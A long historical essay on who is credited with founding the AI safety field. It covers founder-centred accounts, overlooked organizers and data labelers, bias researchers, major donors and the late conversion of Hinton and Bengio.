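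| *Studying People to Study AI*, 2026 | 1980s for its roots, mid-2010s for the field | Bostrom and Yudkowsky, for alignment only; also cites Russell | None for safety, two conferences for ethics | Turing, Good and Vinge; the early institutes |
| Navaie, 2026 | 2011 | Bostrom, then Russell and others | None | Yudkowsky |

Ahmed and colleagues explain the field by practices, so names can be compared across only the other five accounts. Bostrom appears in all five, Yudkowsky in four and Russell in two. The other nine founders Ngo names do not appear in any other account's description of the field's origins.

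This agreement about Bostrom and Yudkowsky is weaker evidence than it looks, because the accounts are not independent. *Studying People to Study AI* cites both *Mind the Gap!* and Ahmed and colleagues. Academics can also cite someone who wrote a famous book more easily than someone who hired staff or ran workshops. Navaie omits Yudkowsky, which shows how much an account depends on its sources. Navaie credits Bostrom with being the first to present alignment as a preventive project separate from making AI more capable, in 2011, but Yudkowsky had published a book-length design for Friendly AI ten years earlier.

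The accounts agree more about when the field changed than about who started it. Burden and colleagues begin their third era shortly after 2014, Ngo sees the field becoming professional in 2014 or 2015, and *Studying People to Study AI* dates the formal development of both safety and ethics from the mid-2010s. Belfield's list of new groups starts in December 2014. So many institutions opened in those years that even historians who disagree about the founders notice the change.

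### Who decided what

Historians who write about networks can easily leave out the people who made the decisions. Saying that a conference "led to" an open letter omits who chose the guests and who wrote the text. The research agenda that accompanied the Puerto Rico letter had three named authors: Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. Ahmed and colleagues' statement that communities "merged" likewise raises the question of who arranged the merger and whether anyone objected.

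Anyone who uses a collective account to assign blame still has to name individuals, because individuals take the specific actions, such as introducing a founder to an investor. Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that the field and the leading AI companies all emerged from one set of ideologies, without which people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI. But when Hendrix asked what policymakers should know, Torres named Yudkowsky and said he had played an integral part in getting DeepMind founded and funded.

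Ngo's list of eleven founders is still a founder-centered account. Adding names does not explain why so many founders appeared at once, or settle who is missing. Ngo recognized the difficulty and offered some possible explanations. One is that blogging was new, so people and ideas could come together in a way later generations cannot easily repeat. Another is that founders may seem brilliant because everybody else is working within a framework the founders devised and know best. If so, some of their reputation comes from having arrived early, much as Merton's successful research centers went on attracting the best students.

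A further objection is that the steps from mailing list to training center explain how a field grows but not what it is about. AI ethics also acquired workshops, institutes and conferences in the 2010s. *Mind the Gap!*, by Roytburg and Miller, found 2,874 papers purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics in the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Two communities with similar institutions thus produced similar amounts of work on different concerns. To explain why the safety community worried about superintelligence, a historian has to look at what its early members read and believed, which leads back to Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

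Defenders of collective accounts can also use the comparison with AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller begin their sketch of that field with critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics, and they name no founder. If AI ethics could grow to the same size without a famous founder, perhaps AI safety could have too. The comparison is imperfect, since AI ethics had documented harms to study and established disciplines to draw on, and AI safety had neither in 2000. Two of the twelve conferences also specialize in ethics, which raises the count for AI ethics.

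A collective account can name the people involved at every step and also show whether each step outlasted them. When Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, its former staff and their students already had other places to work. Roytburg and Miller ran a similar test on a network of 4,564 safety and ethics authors, in which 83.1% of co-author links joined people from the same community. The division is less sharp than this suggests, because more than half of the authors had published work that matched both safety and ethics keywords. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 300 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 90.5%. Both communities survived, but they were less connected to each other. This suggests that the researchers who were hardest to replace in the 2020s were those who worked with both communities, although in practice others might have made the same connections.

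## Contributors whom the histories leave out

Roytburg and Miller's network contains only people listed as authors on papers. Most histories of AI safety also rely on papers and books, so they seldom mention the people who ran offices, organized conferences or labeled data.

### How contributions disappear

Shapin (1989), in *The Invisible Technician*, described how assistants went uncredited in the seventeenth-century laboratory of the chemist Robert Boyle. They operated his equipment, but his reports mostly mention them, without names, when a pump exploded, a substance was impure or a glass was badly ground. "They made machines work, but they could not make knowledge," Shapin wrote. He showed that credit went to the person with the standing to say what an experiment proved, even if somebody else had carried it out.

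According to *Invisible Technicians, Instrument-makers and Artisans* (2016), historians left such people out of the history of science from the start, rather than removing them later. This kind of omission can happen without anyone stealing credit or hiding anything.

Historians can overlook signed work too. They may not read the language it appeared in or follow the conference where its author presented it. Readers also pay less attention to people of low standing, and the Matilda effect is a special case of this.

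When someone complains that a contributor has been neglected, it helps to ask whether the field needed the work, whether people knew about it at the time, and whether the whole record omits it or only popular histories do. A field can need the work without needing the particular person who did it. Boyle, for example, needed an assistant but could perhaps have hired a different one.

### The people who ran the early organizations

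Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, but others did much of the work of running it. Tyler Emerson was its executive director when it held its first Singularity Summit, at Stanford in 2006. Michael Vassar was later its president, and Luke Muehlhauser, who compiled the 2012 timeline of early warnings, ran it after him. The institute was a modest operation whose offices in 2011 were four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

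The summits gave outsiders a place to meet people close to the institute. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, came to speak at the 2010 summit. In the popular story of DeepMind's first funding, Yudkowsky introduces the founders to the investor Peter Thiel, but other people did most of the work of organizing that summit. If the organizers deserve some credit for such meetings, they also share any blame Yudkowsky bears for helping DeepMind.

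In December 2012 the institute sold its name, web domain and summit to another organization, and it became MIRI the next month. As a result, the summit organizers' work is associated with MIRI's former name and an event it no longer owns.

A history of LessWrong that mentions only Yudkowsky, its founder, leaves out the people who kept the site usable. Activity there had fallen sharply by the mid-2010s. A team led by Oliver Habryka rebuilt the site from 2017 on and opened the Alignment Forum in 2018. Much of the field's later discussion took place on those two sites.

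The field needed somebody to do these jobs. Conference organizers are usually easier to replace than people who come up with original arguments, but few capable managers would have wanted to work for a tiny institute on a subject most academics thought eccentric. The institute also listed its staff publicly, so people knew who was doing the work.

These people therefore appear in the written record, and insiders remember them too. Richard Ngo put Vassar and Anna Salamon on his list of founders and Habryka in the group after them. The academic accounts compared earlier leave out all three. Muehlhauser is easier to find because he also wrote a history.

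### Women in the early institutions

Salamon is the only woman among Ngo's eleven founders, which is weak evidence that he overlooked others. If women made up a fifth of the people he could have named, eleven random picks would include at most one woman about 32% of the time. If women made up three tenths, that would happen about 11% of the time. Without a count of who worked in the early institutions, nobody can say which share is closer to the truth. The list may also mainly reflect who had the chance to take part, not who lost credit for their work.

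The Future of Life Institute is a better test. Two of the five people who founded it in 2014 were women, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. The institute organized the Puerto Rico conference and was founded in the period Ngo's list covers, but he left out all five founders, including the three men. Popular accounts usually connect the institute with one of those men, Max Tegmark. He was already a well-known physicist and became its president, so the Matthew effect could have made him more prominent even if the other four had all been men.

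Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI, wrote a 2016 paper on an alternative to machines that maximize, such as the paperclip maximizer. Her "quantilizer" starts from the actions a person might take, keeps, for instance, the best-scoring 1%, and picks one at random. This makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it would be if the person were choosing. If a person would do something disastrous once in ten million cases, the quantilizer would do it at most once in 100,000.

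Taylor's contribution is still on record, since her paper carries her name and is easy to find. Popular retellings of the paperclip story tend to end with the disaster and leave out proposed remedies, whoever wrote them. Her paper also came too late to be part of the field's founding.

### The people who label the data

Training from human feedback depends on people who compare or rate a model's answers. A second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the first one to produce answers that should get high ratings. OpenAI used this method in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with ratings from about 40 contractors. The InstructGPT paper thanks its labelers by name, but hardly any popular account includes them.

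The best-known investigation of such work is Perrigo's (2023) report for TIME, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. It describes about three dozen people who labeled text for OpenAI through Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco. From November 2021 they labeled passages describing violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, rather than rating a chatbot's answers. OpenAI used the labels to build a tool that detects such material. The tool became part of ChatGPT, and the work also helped OpenAI remove toxic text from training data.

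Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52. All four described lasting mental harm, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They also said counseling was rare and unhelpful.

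Sama disputed several points. It put hourly pay at $1.46 to $3.74 after tax and said the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits and supervisors. Three workers told Perrigo they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. It also said workers could see licensed therapists individually at any time. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that OpenAI had believed workers could refuse material without penalty.

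The work ended in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. Sama said it canceled because OpenAI had asked it to collect images, some of them in illegal categories, which OpenAI called a miscommunication. But four employees said their managers attributed the cancellation to an earlier TIME investigation of Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the labelers moved to lower-paid work, and some lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the job "was a way to provide for our families".

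In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop all its work with sensitive content. That May, more than 150 moderators who worked on material for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mathenge, in *Data Workers Organizing*, a documentary by a former Sama worker, traces the union to conditions at the company.

Moderators who had worked on Facebook also sued Meta and Sama. A Kenyan court ruled in February 2023 that Meta could face trial there, and Meta lost its appeal in September 2024. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the court postponed a further ruling in February 2026. According to Ground News' *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* (2026), summarizing an allAfrica report, the court ruled in favor of 187 former moderators that April. These cases concern Facebook moderation, so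 they don't decide whether OpenAI's labelers were treated fairly.

The same month, Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). In November, TIME (2026) reported that Sama was liquidating.

Other Kenyans still do this work. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health care and against strict non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography before starting a second job as the human behind sex chatbots. The agreements are a direct cause of labelers' invisibility because they can prevent them from saying what they worked on or for whom.

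OpenAI called this kind of labeling "a necessary step" in reducing harmful content, but the company could have hired other people to do it. The labelers also came two decades after the Singularity Institute opened, so they cannot have founded the field. They have a strong claim to credit for making products safer. Of the four groups, they have the best case that the record left them out, because OpenAI does not name its outsourcing companies and Perrigo's report appeared only after ChatGPT had become famous.

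Much of what the public now knows about labelers comes from reports of trauma and lawsuits, just as Boyle's readers heard about his assistants when a pump exploded. But Boyle blamed his assistants for the accidents, whereas most criticism today is aimed at employers. Richard Mathenge and Asia have also been able to tell the story themselves.

### Researchers on bias and present harms

Several women who study bias in AI say the industry and the public overlooked their earlier warnings. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) features five of them, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini. Gebru told the magazine, "I've been yelling about this for a long time."

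As a student, Buolamwini found that face-detection software often failed to notice her dark-skinned face, and later that it worked when she put on a white mask. In 2017 she and Gebru began a study of software that classifies faces as male or female. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of white men. Safiya Noble published a book on racism in search engines in 2018, after a search for "Black girls" returned pornography. Noble and Gebru had done similar work without ever meeting, so concern about bias did not have a single founder either.

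In 2020, while Gebru was helping to lead Google's ethical AI team, she and six colleagues wrote a paper warning that large language models absorb stereotypes from the internet and may amplify them. They also warned that crude filters can remove harmless writing by the groups they are supposed to protect. Google told its employees to take their names off the paper. Gebru set conditions for doing so and said she would consider resigning if Google refused them. She says Google then fired her, while Google says she resigned. Jeff Dean, who led AI at Google, said the paper raised valid concerns but ignored too much relevant research. He later apologized for how the company had handled her departure.

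By December 15, 2020, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). The petition shows how many people objected to Google's treatment of her, but not how many accepted her warnings about language models. Face recognition is a clearer example of an unheeded warning. In 2023, years after Buolamwini and Gebru had published their error rates, police arrested Porcha Woodruff after a false match and held her for 11 hours while she was eight months pregnant.

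By 2023, these researchers had public recognition. TIME's list of influential people in AI that year included Gebru and Buolamwini as well as Yudkowsky, and President Biden invited Buolamwini to a discussion of AI's risks that summer.

Their subject is much harder to find in AI safety research. *Whose Safety?* reports on 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none makes it a central subject. The number is low partly because of the method. Silva and Oduro had a language model put each paper in a single category, and their definitions placed discrimination under ethics and catastrophic risk under safety. A paper about racial bias would therefore seldom have counted as safety, even if its author called it safety research.

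Their figures on where papers appeared depend less on those definitions. Of 254 papers that focused on race, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers. That is about one paper in 12 at those conferences and one in 590 at the other seven. A safety researcher who reads only the larger technical conferences will rarely see this work.

### Did they belong to a different field?

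Gebru and Buolamwini worked on different problems from Yudkowsky and Bostrom and have not asked to join their field. Gebru and Émile Torres reject the movement's ideas and trace them to eugenics. Buolamwini told Rolling Stone that lives are at stake "but not because of some super intelligent system". Rumman Chowdhury, another of the five women, called it insane for the people building dangerous AI to present themselves as the only ones able to make it safe. On this view, a historian who adds these women to the founders of AI safety gives them unwanted credit for a project they oppose.

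This objection works against naming them as founders of existential risk research. Rolling Stone asks how the risk of extinction would have changed if people had listened to Gebru, but her paper was about bias and other present harms. Geoffrey Hinton told the magazine he thought superintelligence was a more serious threat than discrimination. Someone who agrees with him can weigh the two warnings differently for a reason unrelated to who made them.

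One answer is that researchers do not decide alone which field their work belongs to. Studies of bias in face recognition count as AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition. Yudkowsky also dislikes the name "AI safety", and nobody leaves him out of the field's history for that reason. But this answer only works if readers accept the broad definition, and both the women and their critics may prefer a narrower one.

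Another answer is that companies now treat some of Gebru's concerns as safety problems. Gebru and her colleagues warned that language models would reproduce toxic text from their training data. OpenAI paid Kenyan workers to help deal with that problem, and described the work as part of building "safe and useful AI systems". OpenAI may have found the problem without Gebru's influence, but its description shows that her subject was already part of safety work in practice. At least two companies, NVIDIA and Cohere, also cover discrimination in their published frameworks for managing serious AI risks.

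The women's main complaint is also about whose warnings got attention, not who belongs to the field. They wanted companies and governments to act on harms they had documented. Objecting that powerful people listened more readily to warnings about extinction doesn't mean they wanted to be counted among the people who gave those warnings. A history of AI safety in the narrow sense can fairly leave them out of its list of founders, but it has to include them if it claims to explain how the public came to worry about AI.

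## Donors and entrepreneurs credited as creators

Donors leave better records than organizers or data labelers, because a gift has an amount and a date. But the size of a gift is weak evidence that the donor helped to create anything. It also matters how early the money came, how much of the budget it covered, whether anybody else would have paid, and whether the donor decided how to use it. A donor who also sets the plan has a better claim to be a founder than a patron who pays for someone else's.

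Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, is a useful test case because it has published lifetime totals for donors who gave at least $5,000 and agreed to be named. The totals in its *Top Contributors* add up to about $39.8 million as of April 30, 2026.

| Donor | Lifetime total | Share of the named total |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15.9 million | 40% |
| Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency founder | $5.4 million | 14% |
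| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3.4 million | 8% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1.63 million | 4% |
| Thiel Foundation | $1.63 million | 4% |
| Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm | $0.13 million | 0.3% |

Their shares of all the money MIRI has received are smaller, since these totals leave out anonymous donors. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* mentions three anonymous cryptocurrency investors who gave at least $500,000 each. Neither page lists Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded the institute at its start.

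### Brian and Sabine Atkins

The Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky on July 27, 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute began accepting donations only in April 2001, after it received tax-exempt status, so the couple probably supplied nearly all of its money for the first eight months. How much they gave is unclear.

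They would also have been hard to replace, since no other backer is known to have come forward for a 20-year-old without a degree. But the plan was his. He had posted "The Plan to Singularity" to three mailing lists in January 2000, and when the institute later stated its purpose on its tax forms, to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", it used his vocabulary.

The Atkinses gave early, paid for most of the budget and had no obvious substitute, yet histories of the field rarely mention them. Richard Ngo's list of eleven founders omits them and every other donor discussed here, though it includes Holden Karnofsky, who decided how to allocate other people's money.

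### Peter Thiel

Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal, first appears in the institute's history in December 2005, when he offered to match up to $100,000 in donations. He joined its board of advisors two months later, and he or his foundation remained an important donor until 2015. Timelines credits the institute with winning his support while Tyler Emerson was executive director, so Yudkowsky may not deserve all the credit.

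Thiel's 4% share of the named total greatly understates how much the institute depended on his money at the time. In February 2011 its staff told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, that they had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year. Thiel had given $250,000, or 36% to 50% of that. His gift exceeded the combined salaries of the four full-time employees, about $226,000, including $80,000 for Yudkowsky. Without it, the institute would have needed $50,000 to $250,000 from other donors or savings to cover its annual spending of about $500,000.

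The institute could not easily absorb such a loss. In 2009 it had reported the theft of $118,803, more than Thiel's matching offer of 2005. *SIAI*, a review of the institute's tax filings, found that Thiel and several other large donors supplied most of the institute's revenue, but that the number of donors was growing. Thiel was probably harder to replace in 2006 than in 2011, when other wealthy people had begun to give.

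### The 2010 Singularity Summit

The best-known result of Thiel's connection with the institute was an investment in DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, and Shane Legg spoke at the institute's annual Singularity Summit, held in San Francisco on August 14 and 15, 2010. They were starting DeepMind to build AGI and needed an investor who would take that goal seriously.

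In Keach Hagey's account, Yudkowsky introduced the two men to Thiel at a party after the talks. Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* quotes a report that a reception on Marina Boulevard opened the summit, so there may have been two parties, or one account may have the order wrong. Hassabis has said that he knew Thiel played chess, so he began by talking about why the game works so well instead of making a sales pitch. Thiel invited the founders back to discuss the company and then invested $2.25 million.

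This story can be told with any of the three men as its hero. If the hero is Thiel, a rich man with unusual taste backed a company that others would have turned away. He had also been paying for much of the institute that hosted the summit, so he had helped fund the meeting place. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, reports that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the idea was so unfashionable. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. He might therefore not have backed DeepMind if it had approached him two years later.

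Yudkowsky's version starts ten years before the party, with the talk that got Legg seriously interested in superintelligence. Yudkowsky's institute also ran the summit. But someone else could easily have introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, or they could have introduced themselves, since they were speakers at an event whose main patron was Thiel and Hassabis had come ready to talk to him about chess.

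In the third version, Hassabis had a plan and found the people he needed to carry it out. Mallaby writes that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd", although he shared its hope that a single leading project would give the best chance of safe AI. DeepMind kept going after Thiel stopped investing, and by 2014 it could choose between an offer from Google and a higher one from Facebook. This suggests Hassabis could attract money without Thiel, but by then DeepMind had several years of work to show, some of which Thiel had paid for.

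All three versions fit the same events and differ mainly over which step was hard to replace. On this evidence, the introduction was the easiest to replace, Thiel's money was harder, and Hassabis was the hardest. Hagey's title says that the relationship between Thiel and Yudkowsky "launched the AI revolution", which goes well beyond this evidence. For that to be true, DeepMind must have depended on their relationship, and the later AI boom must have depended on DeepMind.

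Thiel has since turned against the people he funded. According to Hagey's book about Sam Altman, Thiel warned Altman in late 2023 that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half of OpenAI's staff to believe in the danger. In 2025, Thiel used Yudkowsky as an example of a modern Antichrist. His change of mind does not undo what his money paid for, but it suggests that he had not controlled the institute's direction, since he came to dislike it.

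### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped develop Skype, was one of the donors who made the institute less dependent on Thiel. From December 2010 to January 2011, he and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched gifts to it up to $125,000. That spring he began corresponding with Karnofsky about whether its work was worth supporting. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined their first call.

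Tallinn's personal gifts to MIRI are almost exactly equal to those of Thiel's foundation. He is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so his real share of the named total could be as high as 13%. He has a better claim than Thiel to be called a founder because he helped set up the Future of Life Institute and a center at Cambridge that studies existential risk, though each had several founders.

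People have sometimes given Tallinn too much credit for DeepMind. When a writer in an online discussion said that he and Thiel had funded the company, Tallinn called the sentence "moderately misleading". He said he had not taken part in the first funding round. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. The writer changed the text.

Tallinn's correction may be modest, but it also reduces his share of any blame for the AI race. His denial is more useful than most people's accounts of their own influence because he gave specific facts that could be checked against DeepMind's investment records. It does not absolve him entirely, since investors in later rounds also help a company survive.

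### Elon Musk

In January 2015, shortly after the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. That would have covered the Singularity Institute's spending for 20 years at its 2011 rate. In July the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, about $1.2 million of it from Open Philanthropy. Musk paid for most of the program, but researchers proposed the projects and expert reviewers assessed them, so he was more its funder than its designer.

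Elon Musk's role in OpenAI, which started in December 2015, is bitterly disputed. When he testified against the company in 2026, he said he came up with the idea and the name, recruited the key people and "provided all of the initial funding" (Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial*). He also said OpenAI would not exist without him (Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*).

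In March 2023 Elon Musk said he had donated about $100 million to OpenAI, and Mollman (2023) repeated the figure in *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming ‘$30B market cap for-profit’*. In court he put his donations at $38 million and called himself "a fool" for giving it (The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*). OpenAI (2024) says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others. On those figures, he supplied less than a third of the total.

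Musk's share of the early money was probably higher. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a live blog of the trial, OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018, after he had suspended his quarterly donations. If other donors gave nearly all of that, they gave only a little over $40 million in all other years combined, about as much as he did. He may therefore have supplied half or more of the money before 2018. He could have supplied "all" of the "initial" money only if "initial" means a very short period.

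Musk also made the project look more ambitious. OpenAI says that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had planned to raise $100 million until Musk told them to announce $1 billion. In an email he promised, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." The nonprofit's donations never came close to $1 billion, but the announcement may have helped it recruit people who would have ignored a smaller project.

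Musk's claim to have recruited the key people is partly about Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher who became OpenAI's chief scientist. According to the television station KEYT, OpenAI's lawyer responded that the other founders had put in "sweat equity" while Musk appeared every few weeks to give advice and sometimes shout at people for working too slowly. Musk could have persuaded important people to join and still done little of the daily work.

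By 2017 other people could keep OpenAI going without Musk, though not easily. When Musk withheld money during an argument over control, Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, paid for salaries and operations. Donors in 2018 included foundations linked to Hoffman and to Dustin Moskovitz. But Altman testified that OpenAI had very little cash left, and it raised only half of its $100 million goal for 2018. It is much less clear who would have replaced Musk in 2015.

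Musk funded OpenAI and also tried to set its direction. In 2017 the founders discussed adding a for-profit company in which he would hold a majority stake. He would have appointed four of its 12 board members, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would each have had one seat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk told jurors that his majority stake would have shrunk quickly as others invested. The founders did not agree on terms, and he left in February 2018, so he had little say over the company that later released ChatGPT.

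Musk now says that his co-founders betrayed a charity. In notes of a September 2017 call, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out*, he discusses how to move from a nonprofit to some kind of corporation, which complicates this account. He also calls the new entity an "essentially philanthropic endeavor", which supports his claim that he never wanted an ordinary business. OpenAI chose which notes to publish and had an interest in the outcome of the case.

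The lawsuit did not settle any of this. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026). The judge suggested that the appeal might be difficult because whether he sued in time is a question of fact, and the jury had substantial evidence for its finding.

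Even a ruling on the merits would have been weak evidence of who founded OpenAI. The jury would have had to decide whether Musk's dealings with Altman and Brockman created a charitable trust, and whether the two men breached it. Whether Musk created a trust does not depend on whether the original idea was his.

### Dustin Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has probably given more to AI safety than anyone else. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Their AI safety grants began only in 2015, so Moskovitz deserves a great deal of credit for the field's later size but little for starting it.

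This support came late to MIRI, for example. In May 2012, Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. Open Philanthropy later gave it $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research, and eventually became its largest named donor. By then MIRI had existed for more than 15 years. The grant also shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund a research direction it had not chosen.

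A funder this large can influence a field without telling any researcher what to do, because it decides which groups can hire. Karnofsky and his staff deserve most of the credit for those decisions. Moskovitz and Tuna deserve credit for supplying the money and for letting people who took AI risk seriously advise them on how to use it.

Hardly anyone calls Moskovitz or Karnofsky a creator of OpenAI, although Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was almost four fifths of what Musk says he gave, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The grant came more than a year after OpenAI opened, when Musk had already lent it his name and helped recruit its staff. Moskovitz and Karnofsky also haven't claimed to have had the idea for it.

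### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave large sums long after the field began. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and aimed to give between $100 million and $1 billion that year to AI and other long-term causes. It closed in November, when FTX collapsed, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud at the exchange.

Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, had given money earlier. The trial evidence lists it among OpenAI's donors, and it gave MIRI a total of $132,226. That is less than the $226,000 a year MIRI was paying its four full-time employees in 2011, a decade before most people in the field had heard of him.

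Anthropic opened in 2021 with a plan its founders had already made, and Tallinn led its first investment round. Bankman-Fried's FTX invested the next year, supplying about $500 million of a $580 million round, or 86%. He was funding a company that others had already started, although judged only by share of funding, he would have a better claim to be called a founder of Anthropic than Musk has to be called a founder of OpenAI.

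## Famous deep learning scientists as the public face

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio brought to AI safety the reputations they had earned in another field. Hinton, of the University of Toronto, and Bengio, of the University of Montreal, spent decades developing neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun for that work. In 2023, 23 years after the Singularity Institute opened, they became the best-known people warning that AI might escape human control.

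### From Google to the Hinton Lectures

On May 1, 2023, Hinton announced that he had left Google. *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023), in the New York Times, presented this as a decision to speak freely. Hinton wrote on Twitter that he wanted to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had acted very responsibly (*AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, DW, 2023). He later told Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had timed his exit to fit the newspaper interview (*Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, 2025). So he gave up less than popular retellings suggest, but he did plan the moment as a warning.

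On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction by AI should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people in the AI industry and research had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

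In November 2023 Bengio took charge of the first "State of the Science" report on advanced AI, which *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice* compares to the work of the United Nations' climate panel. It grew into the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs and 30 countries back (*The Montreal Pivot* (2025)). In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI that is safe by design.

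Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024 for his work on neural networks. But in an interview with the Nobel organization that December, he talked about AI's dangers for much longer than the research. The index to Nobel Prize's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) lists almost six minutes on the greatest risks of AI and 38 seconds on what had made him interested in studying AI.

By 2026 Geoffrey Hinton was using his name to draw an audience for Paul Christiano. Hinton hosted the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from November 9 to 11, and Christiano gave all three talks. Christiano had been writing and speaking about alignment for more than a decade, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026*. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible (Wells (2026),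 in *Driverless*).

### When and why they changed their minds

In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton called himself "quite slow" to understand some of the risks of AI. He said other people, whom he did not name, had recognized 20 years earlier that AI might become smarter than humans. The worry had seemed silly to him when neural networks were much worse than people at vision and language. He changed his mind when he realized how much better digital systems are than people at sharing what they learn. In another interview, *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he said he had previously expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take 20 or less.

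Bengio describes his change of mind in more detail in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. In 2019 he read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and understood its arguments intellectually, but he did not absorb what they meant for his own career. He still thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected to be, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning, his own research area. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He started reading more about AI safety only after that, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

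Bengio credits Russell with raising his awareness and Hinton with explaining why human-level AI would quickly become superhuman. Bengio's essay mentions neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom, though they may still have influenced him through Russell, who knew Yudkowsky's ideas. Hinton did mention Yudkowsky in the 2025 interview, describing his certainty of doom as being as extreme as LeCun's confidence that people would stay in control. Hinton often gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out, a figure he called "just gut".

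### The order of the signatures

The extinction statement roughly shows whose names people thought would carry weight. The table compares a later, longer version of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* with a copy archived on May 31, 2023, the day after publication.

| Signer | Place on May 31, 2023 | Place on the longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 1 | 1 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2 | 2 |
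| Shane Legg | 9 | 12 |
| Stuart Russell | 22 | 29 |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | 134 | about 190 |
| Paul Christiano | 272 | about 535 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 277 | about 540 |

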